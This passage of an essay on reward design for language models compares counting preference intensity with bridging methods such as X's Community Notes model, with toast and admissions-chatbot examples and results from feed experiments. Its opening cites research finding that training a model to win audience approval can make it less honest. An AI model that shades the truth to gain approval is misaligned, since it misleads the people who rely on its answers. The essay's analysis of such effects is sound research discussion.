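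*Moloch's Bargain* is good evidence that training a model to win approval can make it less honest. The audience only chose between two messages, and El and Zou kept the majority's choice, so the paper isn't evidence against counting preference intensity. Developers who train on ordinary comparisons without intensity labels could also end up with a less honest model.

### Considered reports and easy substitutes

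Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicted behaviour, and Meta's reward model counted enthusiasm but not dislike. Calculating average utility instead requires a considered report from everyone who receives an output, including those it hurts. If the website had such reports for the toasts, it would favour D but reject H. People could still exaggerate if they knew how the site used their reports, but the site would have no reason to provoke the 40 readers whom H upsets.

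A better version of the objection is that developers won't keep using considered reports. Surveys interrupt people, and few people answer them. Milli and colleagues note that social media companies already collect some stated preferences but still rely mostly on engagement, because it is much more plentiful and easier to optimize. Han and colleagues chose hearts over other signals partly for the same reason. A developer might start by paying 1,000 people to rate outputs carefully and end up counting hearts from a million users, while still calling the result preference intensity.

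People report how much they value an answer when they read it, so even honest and complete reports can miss a polarizing effect. Someone who likes an answer will rate it highly even if it makes them slightly more contemptuous of their opponents. Repeating the survey later might not reveal the problem either, because people whose views have become more extreme may rate extreme answers even higher. Developers have to measure attitudes directly, as researchers did in the social media experiments, to find out whether a chatbot polarizes people.

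### Bridging and Community Notes

Bridging takes the opposite approach and rewards content that gets approval from people who usually disagree with each other. X uses it for Community Notes, where users write notes to add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X displays it if enough people with different points of view find it helpful.

X doesn't ask anyone's politics. It infers viewpoints from how people vote, much as a film service infers taste from what people watch. In the slightly simplified version that Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, describe, the predicted vote of user $u$ on note $n$ is

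$$\hat r_{un} = i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $i_u$ is how readily the user approves of notes in general, and $i_n$ is how helpful people find the note in general. $f_u$ and $f_n$ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a more favourable vote. Fitting the model means choosing all these numbers to make the predictions as close as possible to the real votes, which are 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. X then ranks notes by $i_n$ alone, so approval that comes from a shared viewpoint doesn't raise a note's rank.

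Suppose the toast readers vote in the same way and the fit places the 40 enthusiasts at a viewpoint of 1 and the other 60 readers at −1, with $i_u$ at 0 for everyone. All the readers approve of S, so the model gives it an $i_n$ of 1 and a viewpoint of 0. Only the enthusiasts approve of D, and to match those votes the model must give it an $i_n$ of 0 and a viewpoint of 1. With the two groups at these viewpoints, D's score would still be 0 if its supporters made up 90% of readers or valued it at 1,000.

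The viewpoint term affects D's score only if disagreement about D follows a wider pattern in the votes. If liking D were unrelated to how readers voted on anything else, $f_u f_n$ couldn't explain the split, and D's score would be close to its average vote of −0.2. Bridging therefore discounts disagreements that follow the usual divide between camps, but it handles other differences in taste much as a simple average of the votes would.

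### When agreement across camps is useful

Bridging is useful for correcting misinformation because a correction has to persuade people who are inclined to disagree with it. Peng and Grimmelmann imagine a false claim that one group tends to believe and another to doubt. If only the believers like a reply, it probably repeats the claim. If only the doubters like it, it may be accurate but is unlikely to change the believers' minds. A reply that both groups like is more likely to be both accurate and convincing.

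In one example, a member of Congress implied that she deserved credit for a law that helped her district. A note linked to the record showing that she had voted against the law, but added that she might have worked with local groups. That concession probably helped her supporters accept the correction.

Early evidence reviewed by Peng and Grimmelmann suggests that Community Notes are generally accurate, are persuasive to users and reduce the sharing of misleading posts. But notes often appear too late to stop a post's early spread, perhaps because the algorithm needs many votes to establish agreement. People might also manipulate the system by voting strategically to disguise their viewpoint.

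Bridging could also help with the college-admissions chatbot. Suppose high-income users approve only of a reply that leaves out the Pell Grant, and low-income users approve only of one that mentions it. An ordinary vote goes 80 to 20 against mentioning it. If the fit places the two groups at equal and opposite viewpoints, both replies score 0 and tie, so the majority doesn't win just because it is larger.

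### Bridging in social media feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested in a field experiment whether bridging reduces hostility in ordinary feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension showed 9,386 people either their normal feed or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, as much as it has typically widened in two and a half years.

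The effects of the bridging feeds were less clear. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, but its effect on polarization was not statistically significant. A version that also moved down insults and outrage reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable. This feed was the closest of the three to Community Notes, and its effect was not significant either. Adding news from reliable outlets reduced polarization by 0.044, about as much as anything else did. All five estimates were in the same direction, so the experiment can't establish that approval across parties made the difference.

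Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a company adopted such a feed, because their experiment couldn't change what people saw on phones and because writers would adapt to the new incentives. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post about the experiment, suggests that Meta's earlier tests found no effect because they changed feeds in different ways. Showing people more posts from the other side is different from showing them ones they might like.

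The alternative feeds didn't consistently reduce the time people spent on the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, but time on X rose by 0.32. People reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the feed that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these feeds may have replaced posts that users found valuable and meaningful. The bridging feed that also ranked outrage lower didn't significantly worsen people's reported experiences.

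### The cost to outputs that one group loves

For toasts, that loss could be the main effect. A bridging reward ranks S above D however much the enthusiasts love D. It also doesn't distinguish D from H. If the 60 readers who enjoy H and the 40 it hurts belong to opposing camps, H scores 0 as well, although its average utility is 2.2 points lower than D's. Bridging protects people well against H, but it also protects them, in exactly the same way, from harmless jokes they don't find funny.

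Developers have already trained language models on rewards similar to bridging. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind collected people's written opinions on political and moral questions and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model to write statements that a group whose members held different opinions might accept. A reward model predicted how each member would judge a statement, and the researchers combined these predictions into a group score. People preferred the resulting statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time.

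The method has a similar purpose to Community Notes, but it rewards approval within a particular group and doesn't subtract the approval that shared viewpoints explain. It suits a group that needs a joint statement. Someone who asks a chatbot for an irreverent toast to read to a few friends doesn't need one, but a reward for broad agreement would still favour S.
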